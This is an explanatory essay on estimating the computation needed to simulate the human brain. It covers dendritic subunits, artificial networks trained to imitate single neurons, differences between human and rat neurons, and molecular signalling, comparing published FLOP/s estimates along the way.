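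Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) simulated a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron receiving inputs like those in a living brain. They predicted its voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs linearly and applying one nonlinear function to the total, without modeling branches separately. The two studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the results fit the idea that subunits matter most when different branches receive very different inputs, and it's unclear how often that happens in a behaving animal.

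Both studies tested simple models against more detailed models, not against living cells. If the detailed model leaves out something important, a simple model can match it closely and share the mistake. A high percentage also doesn't show that what the simple model misses is unimportant. Carlsmith compares this with predicting human conversation from statistics about common sounds, changes in volume and turn-taking. Such predictions might get many features of speech right, yet the person making them might be unable to produce a meaningful sentence.

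Naud and colleagues (2014) tested a simple model against real neurons. They injected noisy current into both the cell body and the apical dendrite of layer 5 pyramidal cells in slices, and modelled each cell with two compartments. On average, the model's spikes coincided with the cell's at a rate of 50%, or 72% after adjusting for how much the cell's own responses varied between repeats. When researchers inject current only into the cell body, the best models reach about 76% on the adjusted measure. One extra compartment was therefore enough to predict the cell almost as well with dendritic input as without it. But injected current bypasses the synapses, so the experiment did not test the NMDA receptors that produce much of the interaction between inputs.

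### The tree argument

Dario Amodei suggested a general reason why including dendrites in a neuron model should not require much more computation. In his view, many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up some of a neuron's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the total. The tree-like branching of dendrites limits how many times this can happen between the synapses and the cell body.

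Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron with 1,000 inputs. He assumes 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per nonlinear function, then compares a point neuron with a neuron that has ten subunits of 100 inputs each.

| Operation | Point neuron (FLOP) | Ten subunits (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the 1,000 inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nonlinear functions in the subunits | 0 | 100 |
| Adding up the subunits' outputs | 0 | 10 |
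| Nonlinear function at the cell body | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,010 | 1,120 |

The ten subunits increase the computation required by only 11%. Each one adds 11 FLOP, ten for its nonlinear function and one for adding its output at the cell body.

The tree also limits the number of subunits. Wherever branches join, two or more signals become one, so 1,000 inputs can pass through at most 999 junctions. Even one subunit for every input would add only 11,000 FLOP, about eleven times what the point neuron uses. The true limit may be lower, because 10 FLOP is a generous allowance. A standard S-shaped function takes about 4, which would reduce the maximum increase to about fivefold.

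The limit would not hold if every synapse could interact directly with every other. The computation required could then grow with the square of the number of synapses, up to a million interactions for 1,000 inputs. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, understood the tree argument to rule this out, because activity in one part of the tree can't quickly affect a distant part. Spikes that travel back from the cell body complicate this argument, since signals then flow in both directions. Barak Pearlmutter, another of the experts, still expected dendrites to multiply the computation by only a small constant, though he thought very complicated interactions within a branch could change that.

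A simulated neuron can do much more with only a small increase in computation. When Eliasmith built models of attention, he needed more simulated neurons than seemed biologically realistic. He thought that adding certain nonlinear dendrites would greatly reduce that number, while perhaps doubling the computation.

### Counting events and counting time steps

The tree argument compares two models that both process all 1,000 inputs at every step. The standard estimate instead counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. The point neuron then needs much less computation, but the subunits need less only if a computer can also skip updating them between spikes.

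If each of a neuron's 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, one synaptic event arrives every millisecond on average, and adding it takes 1 FLOP. If the model also divides the dendrites into 100 subunits and recalculates each of them every millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, the subunits take 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, 1,000 times as much as the addition. That is 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, compared with 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain with the additions alone.

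Part of this increase comes from treating the two models differently. If the computer also recalculates the point neuron's nonlinear function every millisecond, the point neuron requires 11 FLOP per millisecond and the neuron with subunits about 1,110, so the ratio falls to about 100. In either case, the tree argument's elevenfold limit no longer applies. But 10^17 FLOP/s is still only the top of the standard range. Exceeding it would require more subunits, more frequent updates or more computation within each subunit.

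A computer probably would not have to recalculate every subunit every millisecond. In this example each subunit has ten synapses, so it receives a spike only about every 100 milliseconds. If its voltage only decays between spikes, the computer can update it when the next spike arrives, covering the whole interval in one calculation. Each update then takes about 12 FLOP (two additions and one nonlinear function), and simulating the whole brain takes about 10^15 FLOP/s.

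This shortcut works less well while a branch is changing on its own, as it does during an NMDA spike. But the computer could update only the active branches. Suppose each of the 100 subunits has one 50-millisecond spike per second, and the computer recalculates the subunit every millisecond during the spike. This would take 50,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. This spike rate is probably too high, since voltage imaging in awake mice found that spikes confined to one branch were rare.

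Event-based models also need little computation to capture precise timing. Some neurons in an owl's auditory system respond to time differences of less than 10 microseconds. Recalculating 100 subunits in every neuron every 10 microseconds would raise the compute required from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP/s. An event-based model can avoid these extra updates by recording exactly when each spike arrives.

Paul Christiano, another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought that a computer could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then calculate all the resulting spikes at once. Brain circuits contain loops, so a neuron's output can affect its own input, but only after its spikes have travelled along an axon to other cells. The computer can therefore collect inputs for at least that long before calculating the spikes. Sarpeshkar's estimate is more optimistic, because it includes a Hodgkin-Huxley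 calculation only when a neuron fires. Carlsmith doubted this, because the computer would have to do some calculation more often to determine whether the neuron fires.

Some large brain simulations already combine the two methods. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) updated each neuron at every time step but each synapse only when a spike involved it. On ordinary AI hardware, however, skipping idle parts may save less than calculated, because the hardware often multiplies by zero anyway. Carlsmith treated this waste as an engineering problem that better chips could reduce. That is reasonable when estimating how much computation is enough in principle, but someone planning to use a particular machine would have to include the waste.

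### Dendritic spikes as AND and OR gates

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues that a model of dendrites may need no multiplication or addition. In a deliberately simplified example, he imagines dendrites with clusters of ten neighbouring synapses. A cluster produces a dendritic spike only if all ten synapses are active at the same time, and clusters do not affect one another. A computer can then check whether any dendritic spike occurs by using AND within each cluster and OR between clusters.

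Byrnes says that the usual multiply-and-add calculation is too complicated for this neuron because it is a wasteful way to compute AND. He also considers it too simple, since it lumps together distant synapses that cannot jointly produce a spike.

Nonlinear dendrites could greatly reduce the computation needed to simulate a neuron. For example, with 1,000 synapses in 100 clusters, the calculation takes 900 ANDs and 99 ORs on single bits. A simple circuit for adding two 8-bit numbers uses about 40 logic gates, so these 999 operations take about as much circuitry as 25 additions. A point neuron that processed every input would need 1,000 additions.

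A realistic model of dendrites would need some arithmetic and memory as well as logic. Yoon found that activity in a single distant branch often isn't enough to make the neuron fire, so the cell body has to combine the effects of several branches. Synapses also differ in strength, and NMDA currents last for tens of milliseconds, so a model must keep track of how much input arrived and when. But Byrnes's example does show that modeling nonlinear dendrites need not take much computation, so evidence that inputs interact is not enough to justify a higher estimate of the brain's compute.

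### Disagreement among the experts

Among the experts who favoured simple models, Anthony Zador thought integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, would be adequate. Stephen Baccus recalled estimates that about five dendritic subunits would be enough. Markus Meister thought two point neurons, one for the cell body and basal dendrites and one for the tuft, could represent a cortical pyramidal cell fairly well with about twice the computation of a single point neuron. Dong Song believed a spiking model without detailed ion channels would be sufficient, but doubted that the Izhikevich model was rich enough.

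Kurzweil's allowance of 1,000 calculations per synaptic event is far higher. In the main text of his 2005 book, he says neuron simulations indicate that this many are needed to capture nonlinear interactions in dendrites and other parts of the cell. Recalculating 100 subunits every millisecond gives the same factor of 1,000, so a version of that model that updates only when events occur might need far fewer calculations.

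Eric Jonas, another of the experts, thought that active dendrites could conceivably require one to five orders of magnitude more computation than a model that only adds its inputs. If the simpler model uses 1 FLOP per synaptic event, this gives a range of 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Kording described a possibility near the top of that range, in which each neuron is equivalent to a three-layer network that trains itself internally, and the brain needs 10^20 multiplications per second. His figure includes learning, so only part of it is for dendrites. Tim Dettmers's 2015 estimate of about 10^21 FLOP/s also includes computation by dendrites.

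These opinions are weak evidence, as several of the experts acknowledged. Zador told Open Philanthropy that gut feeling and scientific taste largely shaped his views, and Kording said that people often take a position without much evidence if it makes their own research more important. Carlsmith warned that his way of finding experts may have favoured people who preferred low estimates.

Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, put the burden of proof on anyone proposing a simplification. Although the worm has only 302 neurons, he said no model reproduced even half of its nervous system's behaviour. That failure is weak evidence of how much computation dendrites require, because researchers were only beginning to measure the worm's neural activity well enough to build such a model, and more computing power would not supply those measurements.

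Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist, raised the most direct objection to the tree argument. He considered it a guess that a small network of subunits could reproduce a neuron's response to realistic inputs. The shape of the tree limits the number of subunits, but not how complicated the calculation inside each one is. He pointed out that the network behind Carlsmith's figure for the compartmental model needed seven layers once the simulated neuron included NMDA currents. Other features of neurons might require many more. He said that ten layers might be manageable and 500 would be a serious problem, but that nobody knew the true number.

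Even so, Druckmann said he would be extremely surprised if future working models of human intelligence contained large amounts of biophysical detail. He expected them to look like giant networks of simple artificial neurons, which would reproduce the useful effects of real neurons' nonlinearities more efficiently.

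## Artificial networks trained to imitate a single neuron

Druckmann's objection depends on how complicated a neuron's response to its inputs is. Researchers can measure this by training an artificial neural network to predict the response and seeing how large the network must be. The best-known such experiment implies about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, roughly 20,000 times the top of the standard estimate. Later networks have imitated the same neuron with about a thousandth of the computation.

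### The seven-layer network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, started from a compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. The model has 639 compartments and 12 types of ion channel in its dendrites. The researchers placed one excitatory synapse, with both AMPA and NMDA receptors, and one inhibitory synapse on each compartment, for 1,278 inputs in all.

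They sent random spikes to these synapses and varied the rates over periods from 10 milliseconds to a second. The maximum input matched that of 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four, so each simulated synapse represented several real ones. The simulated neuron fired about once a second.

An artificial network was then trained to predict, from the preceding input spikes alone, whether the neuron would fire in each millisecond and what the voltage at its cell body would be. The researchers first tried this with an integrate-and-fire neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit imitated well. The layer 5 neuron was much harder to imitate. Even deep and wide fully connected networks failed, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units, which the researchers call channels, succeeded. Each unit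 in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs over a recent stretch of time and applies a nonlinear function. Units in later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before.

This network explained 94.6% of the variance in the neuron's voltage. For spikes, the researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond in which the neuron fires than to a random millisecond in which it doesn't. The network's AUC was 0.9911, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Because the neuron is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, even this AUC means that on average about nine silent milliseconds per second score higher than a spike does. Some of these errors are harmless, such as predicting a spike one millisecond early.

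The researchers then removed the NMDA currents and increased the input to keep the neuron firing at the same rate. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913 and explained 95.0% of the voltage variance. With NMDA currents present, a network of that size reached an AUC of only 0.9769, which means that, on average, it scored about 23 of every 1,000 silent milliseconds higher than a millisecond with a spike.

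NMDA currents make prediction harder partly because they let neighbouring synapses affect one another for longer (in this model they decay over 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 for AMPA currents). They also make distant synapses matter. Without them, the network gave inputs to the apical tuft almost no weight, even though the simulated dendrite could still produce calcium spikes.

A network with four hidden units was enough to imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses in a simulated mouse neuron. It even predicted how the voltage at the cell body would depend on the order in which the synapses became active. Most of the difficulty of imitating the layer 5 neuron therefore seems to come from combining many branches.

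Beniaguev and colleagues concluded that cortical networks are "deeper" and potentially more powerful than their wiring suggests. In the version published in *Neuron* in 2021, the artificial network that imitates a single neuron has five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research centre where the three work, gives its size as 600 to 900 artificial neurons. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, rounded the size up to 1,000 and inferred that people probably underestimate animal brains when they compare them with artificial networks.

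Counting units is a poor way to make that comparison because seven layers of 128 units contain only 896 units, while nearly all the computation is in the roughly ten million connections between them. The result also doesn't imply that a neuron can learn ten million separate values. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested that learning changes only the weights on the network's inputs, which correspond to synapses, and leaves the deeper layers fixed.

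### From one neuron to the whole brain

Carlsmith calculated the network's compute from its dimensions, assuming that every layer looks back over 35 milliseconds.

| Part of the network | Calculation | Multiply-and-add steps per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1,278 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 units | 5.7 million |
| Six later layers | 6 × 128 units × 35 milliseconds × 128 units | 3.4 million |
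| Total | | 9.2 million |

Each step is two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and there are 1,000 milliseconds in a second, so the network needs about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Beniaguev told Carlsmith that the estimate for one neuron looked about right. That estimate is approximate because the researchers gave the first layer a longer window than the others.

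The standard estimate is 1 to 100 FLOP for each synaptic event. The simulated neuron receives at most 16,000 spikes a second, so the network uses more than a million FLOP per event. If each FLOP erased four bits, a brain working at this rate would use its whole power supply even at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit.

Multiplying by 10^11 treats every neuron in the brain as a large cortical pyramidal cell. Lennie's energy calculation used 19 billion cortical neurons, but later counts are closer to 16 billion, which reduces the total to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Most of the brain's other neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and typically have about four inputs each. Even if every neuron outside the cortex needed a Hodgkin-Huxley model, together they would add only about 10^17 FLOP/s.

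The cortical figure is probably still too high for rat-like neurons, because it is calculated as if every cortical neuron were as hard to imitate as a layer 5 pyramidal cell. These cells are among the largest in the cortex, and many cortical neurons are not pyramidal cells.

A computer could also skip the silent inputs. At most about 16 of the 1,278 inputs carry a spike in any millisecond, so a 35-millisecond window holds at most about 560 spikes and about 44,000 zeros. Each spike takes one addition in each of the 128 units, which reduces the first layer from 11.5 million FLOP per millisecond to about 72,000. The six later layers receive graded values instead of spikes, so they still take 6.9 million FLOP per millisecond. The total falls by a factor of only 2.6, to about 10^20 FLOP/s for the cortex.

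### Smaller networks that imitate the same neuron

A network found by training gives an upper bound on the computation needed to imitate the simulated neuron to a given accuracy. Even if smaller networks fail, training may have missed a small network that would succeed. Beniaguev and colleagues made this point. They had tried only fully connected and temporal convolutional designs, thought that other designs would probably be more compact, and released their data so that others could look for them.

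Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a much smaller network that imitates a neuron. A real neuron carries its state forward in its voltage and in the concentrations of ions and molecules inside it. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron imitates this with memory units whose values decay over time, whereas a convolutional network computes the neuron's state from a window of past inputs.

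The most compact version, the Branch-ELM, makes its prediction in four steps each millisecond:

1. Every incoming spike leaves a trace at its synapse, which decays over about 5 milliseconds.
2. The model adds up the weighted traces in 45 overlapping groups of 100 neighbouring synapses. These groups represent dendritic branches.
3. A small network with one hidden layer takes the 45 totals and the current values of 20 memory units, and calculates how much each memory unit should change.
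4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

Spieler and colleagues trained several models on Beniaguev and colleagues' data and treated an AUC of 0.991 as good enough. The table lists the size of each model that reached this level, with a point neuron for comparison. The last two columns assume two FLOP per parameter per millisecond. An LSTM is an older, general-purpose type of network with memory.

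| Model | Trained parameters | AUC | FLOP/s for 16 billion cortical neurons | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire (point neuron) | 1,280 | 0.912 | 4 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 2 × 10^17 | 1 × 10^18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 3 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^18 |
| ELM without branches | 53,000 | above 0.991 | 2 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^19 |
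| LSTM | 266,000 | above 0.991 | 9 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 3 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^21 |

The Branch-ELM with 8,104 parameters uses about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, roughly a thousandth as much as the seven-layer network. This estimate is based on the parameter count, so it leaves out some operations, such as making the traces decay, which could add about 50%. With the busiest input, the model uses about 1,000 FLOP per synaptic event, which happens to match the figure Kurzweil assumed in 2005.

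These results count against the point neuron. Its AUC of 0.912 means that, on average, about 88 silent milliseconds per second score higher than a millisecond with a spike, compared with eight or nine for the Branch-ELM. But the results also support Amodei's argument that dendrites add little computation. The smaller Branch-ELM has only about four times as many parameters as the point neuron, within the elevenfold limit in Carlsmith's example for models that process every input at every step.

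The Branch-ELM partly addresses Druckmann's worry about depth, since it has one hidden layer instead of seven. But its memory units feed back into the hidden layer every millisecond, so the effects of a single spike can pass through the layer many times. The model gets the benefit of depth by reusing the same few weights. Spieler and colleagues found that it needed 10 to 20 memory units, and that time constants of around 25 milliseconds were the most useful.

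More surprisingly, the model only adds up the inputs to each branch and does all its nonlinear computation in the small network that combines the totals. Giving each branch its own nonlinear function made the predictions slightly worse. Spieler and colleagues took this as evidence that computation within a branch is nearly linear. The random inputs may partly explain this result, because they seldom produce the clusters of active synapses that trigger NMDA spikes. If real inputs are more clustered, the model might need more parameters. The location of a synapse still matters, since the model performed worse when the researchers ignored which inputs were neighbours.

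The event-based method can reduce the Branch-ELM's compute further. All the model's traces decay at the same rate, so a computer can keep one decaying total for each of the 45 branches instead of tracking 4,500 synapses separately. When a spike arrives, the computer adds that synapse's weight to the branch's total. Adding up the inputs then takes about 100 FLOP per millisecond instead of 9,000, and the whole model takes about 7,300 FLOP per millisecond. For 16 billion cortical neurons, this comes to 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is about the top of the standard range.

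The original figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s is therefore poor evidence for a very high brain compute estimate, because most of it reflects the design of one network and the assumption that every neuron in the brain resembles a layer 5 pyramidal cell. The smaller figures cover how a neuron turns inputs into spikes but not how it learns. They are also upper bounds only for imitating this simulation at this accuracy, so a more detailed simulation or a stricter accuracy standard could require a larger network.

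Spieler and colleagues also tested ELM neurons on machine-learning tasks. In one, a single ELM neuron saw an image of 128 × 128 pixels one pixel at a time and had to decide whether a path connected two dots. It was right 77% of the time, but it had about 100,000 parameters, far more than it needed to imitate the rat neuron. The researchers warned against drawing conclusions from this about what single biological neurons can learn.

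### Human neurons are harder to imitate

Imitating human pyramidal neurons might take larger networks than imitating rat ones. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (*PNAS*, July 2026), Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues compared the two species using a fixed network of three layers with 128 units each. They trained it separately on 12 rat and 12 human neuron models, from layers 2 to 6 of the cortex, and measured how well it imitated each. The group includes all three researchers from the 2020 experiment.

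Their Functional Complexity Index turns the AUC into a score that rises as a neuron becomes harder to imitate:

FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

For a neuron that fires once a second, 1000 × (1 − AUC) is roughly the number of silent milliseconds per second that score higher than the millisecond containing the spike. An index of 0 corresponds to one such millisecond, and an index of 1 corresponds to a hundred.

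The human models averaged 0.38 and the rat models 0.22. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, which contains the trained networks, lists the score for every cell, and the lowest human score (0.31) is higher than the highest rat score (0.25). The species difference is consistent across these models but modest in absolute terms. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. At those AUCs, about six silent milliseconds per second in human cells, and three in rat cells, get a higher score than a millisecond with a spike.

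Both the synapses and the shape of the cells contribute to the gap. The human models had human-type synapses, with stronger conductances and a steeper NMDA response to voltage. When the researchers gave all 24 cells rat-type synapses, the gap narrowed but remained statistically significant. The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index and explained 74% of its variation. The number of branches between forks explained only 29%.

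Aizenbud and colleagues also reported that combinations of features predict the index better, and that 23 features explain it completely. The perfect fit means little, because any 23 unrelated measurements would almost certainly fit 24 cells perfectly. Even the best combinations of two to four features probably look more predictive than they are, since the researchers chose them from 58 candidates.

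In rats, layer 5 cells were harder to imitate than those in layers 2 and 3, but in humans, cells in layers 2 and 3 were harder than those in layers 4 and 5. Layers 2 and 3 also take up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in rats, so a whole-brain estimate based on the assumption that rat layer 5 cells are the most demanding might miss extra complexity in the upper layers of the human cortex.

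The index doesn't show how many more FLOP/s a human neuron needs, because the researchers used networks of the same depth and width for every cell. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares one human and one rat cell from layers 2 and 3 using networks of several depths. Accuracy was lower for the human cell at every depth, but this doesn't show how small a better-designed network could be. The released networks are large, with files of 59 megabytes each, which implies about 15 million weights and 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.

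Three layers were enough for the human cells by the standard of the earlier experiments. Every human network in the release has an AUC above 0.992, higher than the 0.991 that Spieler and colleagues accepted for the rat neuron. But the results aren't directly comparable. The names of the released models describe the dendrites as passive and the cell body as simple, which suggests that the simulations left out the dendrites' own sodium and calcium channels. If so, they tested the effects of NMDA receptors and cell shape, but not of the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in human tissue.

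One way to allow for human complexity is to scale the computation with the number of synapses. Human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 have about 30,000 excitatory synapses each, nearly four times the 8,000 in the rat simulation. A tenfold increase would also allow for steeper NMDA responses and calcium spikes. Applying it to the Branch-ELM gives about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the cortex, one and a half orders of magnitude above the standard range but still a hundredth of the seven-layer network's figure. The factor of ten is a guess, and a compact network trained on a fully active human neuron model would give a much better estimate.

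Some descriptions of this research go further. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), a press release about the *PNAS* paper, suggests that the work may inspire AI built from more powerful artificial neurons. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* describes many of the brain's neurons as deep networks themselves. Both assume that a neuron that is hard to predict also does a lot of useful computation, an assumption the imitation experiments did not test.

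### Predicting real neurons

All of these networks learned from simulated neurons, but researchers have also trained networks on recordings from real cells, mostly in the retina, where they can control the incoming light and record the outgoing spikes. Carlsmith lists several examples. Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a two-layer network with memory on cells from primate retinas, and it captured 80% of the explainable variance in their responses to natural images. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a three-layer convolutional network on salamander retinas. Its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at more than 0.7, compared with 0.8 between the cells' own responses to repeats of the same images.

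Carlsmith estimates that such deep networks, including the seven-layer one, need roughly 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. Simpler models can also do well. In a 2016 talk, Markus Meister reported a correlation of 80% between a retinal cell's response to a naturalistic film and the predictions of a model with one weighted sum and one nonlinear function. The cell's responses to repeated showings had a correlation of about 85% to 90% with each other. These experiments used different animals and images, so their results can't be used to rank the models, but they show that a large network can be much larger than the smallest one that works.

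Retinal models predict spikes from images, so they imitate a whole circuit rather than a single cell's response to its synapses. The retina also lacks some of the dendritic mechanisms found in cortical pyramidal cells. Song and colleagues (2007) came closer to a test in the hippocampus, a region deeper in the brain that is important for memory. They recorded spikes entering and leaving part of it while rats performed a memory task, and reported predicting the output millisecond by millisecond with about 95% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because a model that always predicted silence would be right 99.9% of the time for a neuron that fires once a second.

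Nobody knows how accurate a neuron model has to be. The seven-layer network and the ELM neuron both had to predict individual spikes to the nearest millisecond, and some brain circuits, such as those that locate sounds, do depend on precise timing. Carlsmith guessed that in many other cases only the firing rate matters, partly because real neurons respond somewhat differently each time they receive the same stimulus. Another reason comes from a large simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman (2007), in which changing a single spike among millions reorganised the whole network's activity within half a second. Brains keep working despite such small random variations, so they probably don't rely on the exact timing of every spike. A model that only had to predict the number of spikes in each tenth of a second could update less often and might need fewer parameters, but the imitation experiments did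 not measure how much computation that would save.

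## Molecular signalling inside and between neurons

The artificial networks in those experiments imitated simulated neurons whose ion channels and synapses had fixed properties. In a living neuron, chemical reactions keep changing these properties. These processes can last from milliseconds to potentially a lifetime, according to *Understanding molecular signaling cascades in neural disease using multi-resolution models* (Viswan and Bhalla, 2023). Carlsmith expected such reactions, and the chemical messages that cells send outside synapses, to add little to his estimate. Other estimates for the brain's chemistry range from 10^17 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on what they include.

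### From a receptor to an ion channel

At a fast synapse, the neurotransmitter opens an ion channel directly, and ions cross the membrane in less than 2 milliseconds. At a slow synapse, it starts a chain of reactions inside the cell. Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, outlines the usual chain. Noradrenaline, which the brain releases during arousal, is a good example:

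1. Noradrenaline, the first messenger, binds to a receptor on the outside of the cell.
2. The receptor activates a G protein on the inner side of the membrane. The G protein activates an enzyme that makes many copies of a small molecule, cyclic AMP, which is the second messenger.
3. Cyclic AMP spreads through the cell and activates a protein kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins.
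4. The added phosphate changes how easily certain ion channels open.

In pyramidal neurons of the hippocampus, this chain weakens a potassium current that normally slows the cell's firing during a long input. The same input then produces more spikes until other enzymes remove the phosphate. Such effects last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes.

A modeller may not need to simulate any of these steps. Izhikevich's neuron model already has a parameter for how much firing slows down, and noradrenaline's effect amounts to a gradual change in it. Suppose chemical signals adjust ten parameters in every neuron, and a computer recalculates each of them ten times a second at 100 FLOP a time. That takes 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, about as much as running the Izhikevich model itself.

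This shortcut assumes that a simple rule relates the noradrenaline level outside the cell to the change in the channel. The proteins that link the two could, in principle, do something much more complicated.

### Proteins as switches, amplifiers and timers

In *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells* (1995), the best-known description of proteins as computing devices, the Cambridge zoologist Dennis Bray treats each protein as a unit with an input and an output. For an enzyme, the input is the concentration of the substance it acts on, and the output is the rate at which it makes its product. In the simplest enzymes, the output rises smoothly and levels off as the input increases. Many proteins with several subunits instead respond weakly until the input reaches a narrow range, where the output rises steeply, much like a switch.

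CaM kinase II is an enzyme abundant in the brain. Calcium activates it with the help of another protein, and it then attaches phosphate to many targets, including itself. Once it carries enough phosphate, it stays active even if the calcium disappears, which may help synapses store memories. Its activity also depends on the frequency, size and number of calcium pulses.

Proteins can combine signals too. If two kinases each add phosphate to a different site on a protein, and the protein works only when both sites carry phosphate, it computes AND. If phosphate at either site is enough, it computes OR. Glycogen synthase, which liver and muscle cells use to store sugar, has at least ten such sites and responds to six or more kinases.

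Chains of enzymes amplify signals, since each enzyme molecule can act on many others. In the eye, light striking a single molecule of the pigment rhodopsin can lead to the breakdown of 100,000 molecules of cyclic GMP, a relative of cyclic AMP. Reactions that run at different speeds also let a cell track changes over time. When a swimming bacterium, which has no neurons, detects food, a signal takes less than a tenth of a second to reach the motor that drives its tail. Two other enzymes adjust the sensitivity of its receptors over several seconds. This slower adjustment works as a short memory, so the bacterium can compare its surroundings with those of a few seconds ago and swim towards food.

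Even a tiny circuit of proteins can respond in a more complex way than switching on at a threshold. Bray and a colleague simulated two receptors that act on one target protein, changed seven reaction rates at random, and kept the changes that brought the circuit closer to a chosen response. The resulting circuit responded most strongly to a moderate concentration and less to higher ones. A response of this kind could let a human dendrite compute exclusive-or.

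Thagard also cites a 1997 proof that chemical reactions can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is a simple imaginary device that can do anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory.) The proof shows that someone could arrange chemicals to do this, but it doesn't show how much computation a neuron's chemicals do each second. Networks of very simple artificial neurons have the same theoretical power.

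Bray thought the comparison with computers suited proteins that mainly carry signals, but not the many that build structures, produce movement or make other substances. He also pointed out that a single protein molecule can usually take only two shapes. A smooth response comes from a large population of molecules, in which the input determines what fraction is active. A model can often represent that fraction with one number, however many molecules there are.

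### Estimates that count molecules

In response to Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts, Thagard, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, counted each protein molecule as a processor. He multiplied about a billion protein molecules in a typical cell by 100 billion neurons and gave the result as 10^17 processors (the product is actually 10^20). He then multiplied 10^17 by a million to reach 10^23 calculations per second.

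The first multiplication is slightly off. A billion times 100 billion is 10^20, which would make the total 10^26. The factor of a million is a bigger problem. It is a guess at how many neurons one neuron could influence through hormones, and Thagard conceded that he didn't know how to estimate this. The number of connections between cells doesn't show how often a protein acts, so the product isn't a rate of calculation.

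Counting kinds of protein instead of individual molecules gives a very different result. By Thagard's figures, a typical cell contains about 10,000 kinds. If a computer tracked one concentration for each kind and updated it ten times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, simulating the chemistry would take 10^6 FLOP/s for one neuron and 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This model is too simple, because a protein can have several states and its concentration can vary within a neuron.

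Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom allowed for these differences in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software. The roadmap, written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes eleven levels of detail and estimates the computation needed for most of them. The table shows the more detailed levels, all of which assume 1,000 FLOP for each update.

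| What the simulation tracks | Number of items | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages and ion channels | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolites and neurotransmitters (the metabolome) | 10^16 compartments × 100 substances | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Proteins and gene expression (the proteome) | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 substances | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 proteins × 10 states | 10^4 | 10^27 |
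| Locations of protein complexes | 10^16 compartments × 1,000 substances × 100 states or locations | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project to build detailed simulations of the cortex, has estimated that a molecular simulation of the human brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for tracking the locations of protein complexes.

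All these totals depend heavily on how the simulation works. The metabolome figure comes from updating every substance every 0.1 milliseconds, the same time step as for voltages. If concentrations change appreciably only over tenths of a second, ten updates a second would be enough, and the total would fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP/s. Using 10 FLOP per update instead of 1,000 would then reduce it to 10^20 FLOP/s, and also using 10^15 compartments, as for voltages, would reduce it to 10^19.

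A simulation can't always take such long steps, because some reactions, such as calcium binding to a protein, finish within milliseconds. Modellers can often assume that these reactions have already settled instead of simulating them. But even 10^19 FLOP/s is 100 times the top of the standard estimate, mainly because it includes separate chemistry for roughly every synapse. Whether that much detail is needed depends largely on how synapses learn.

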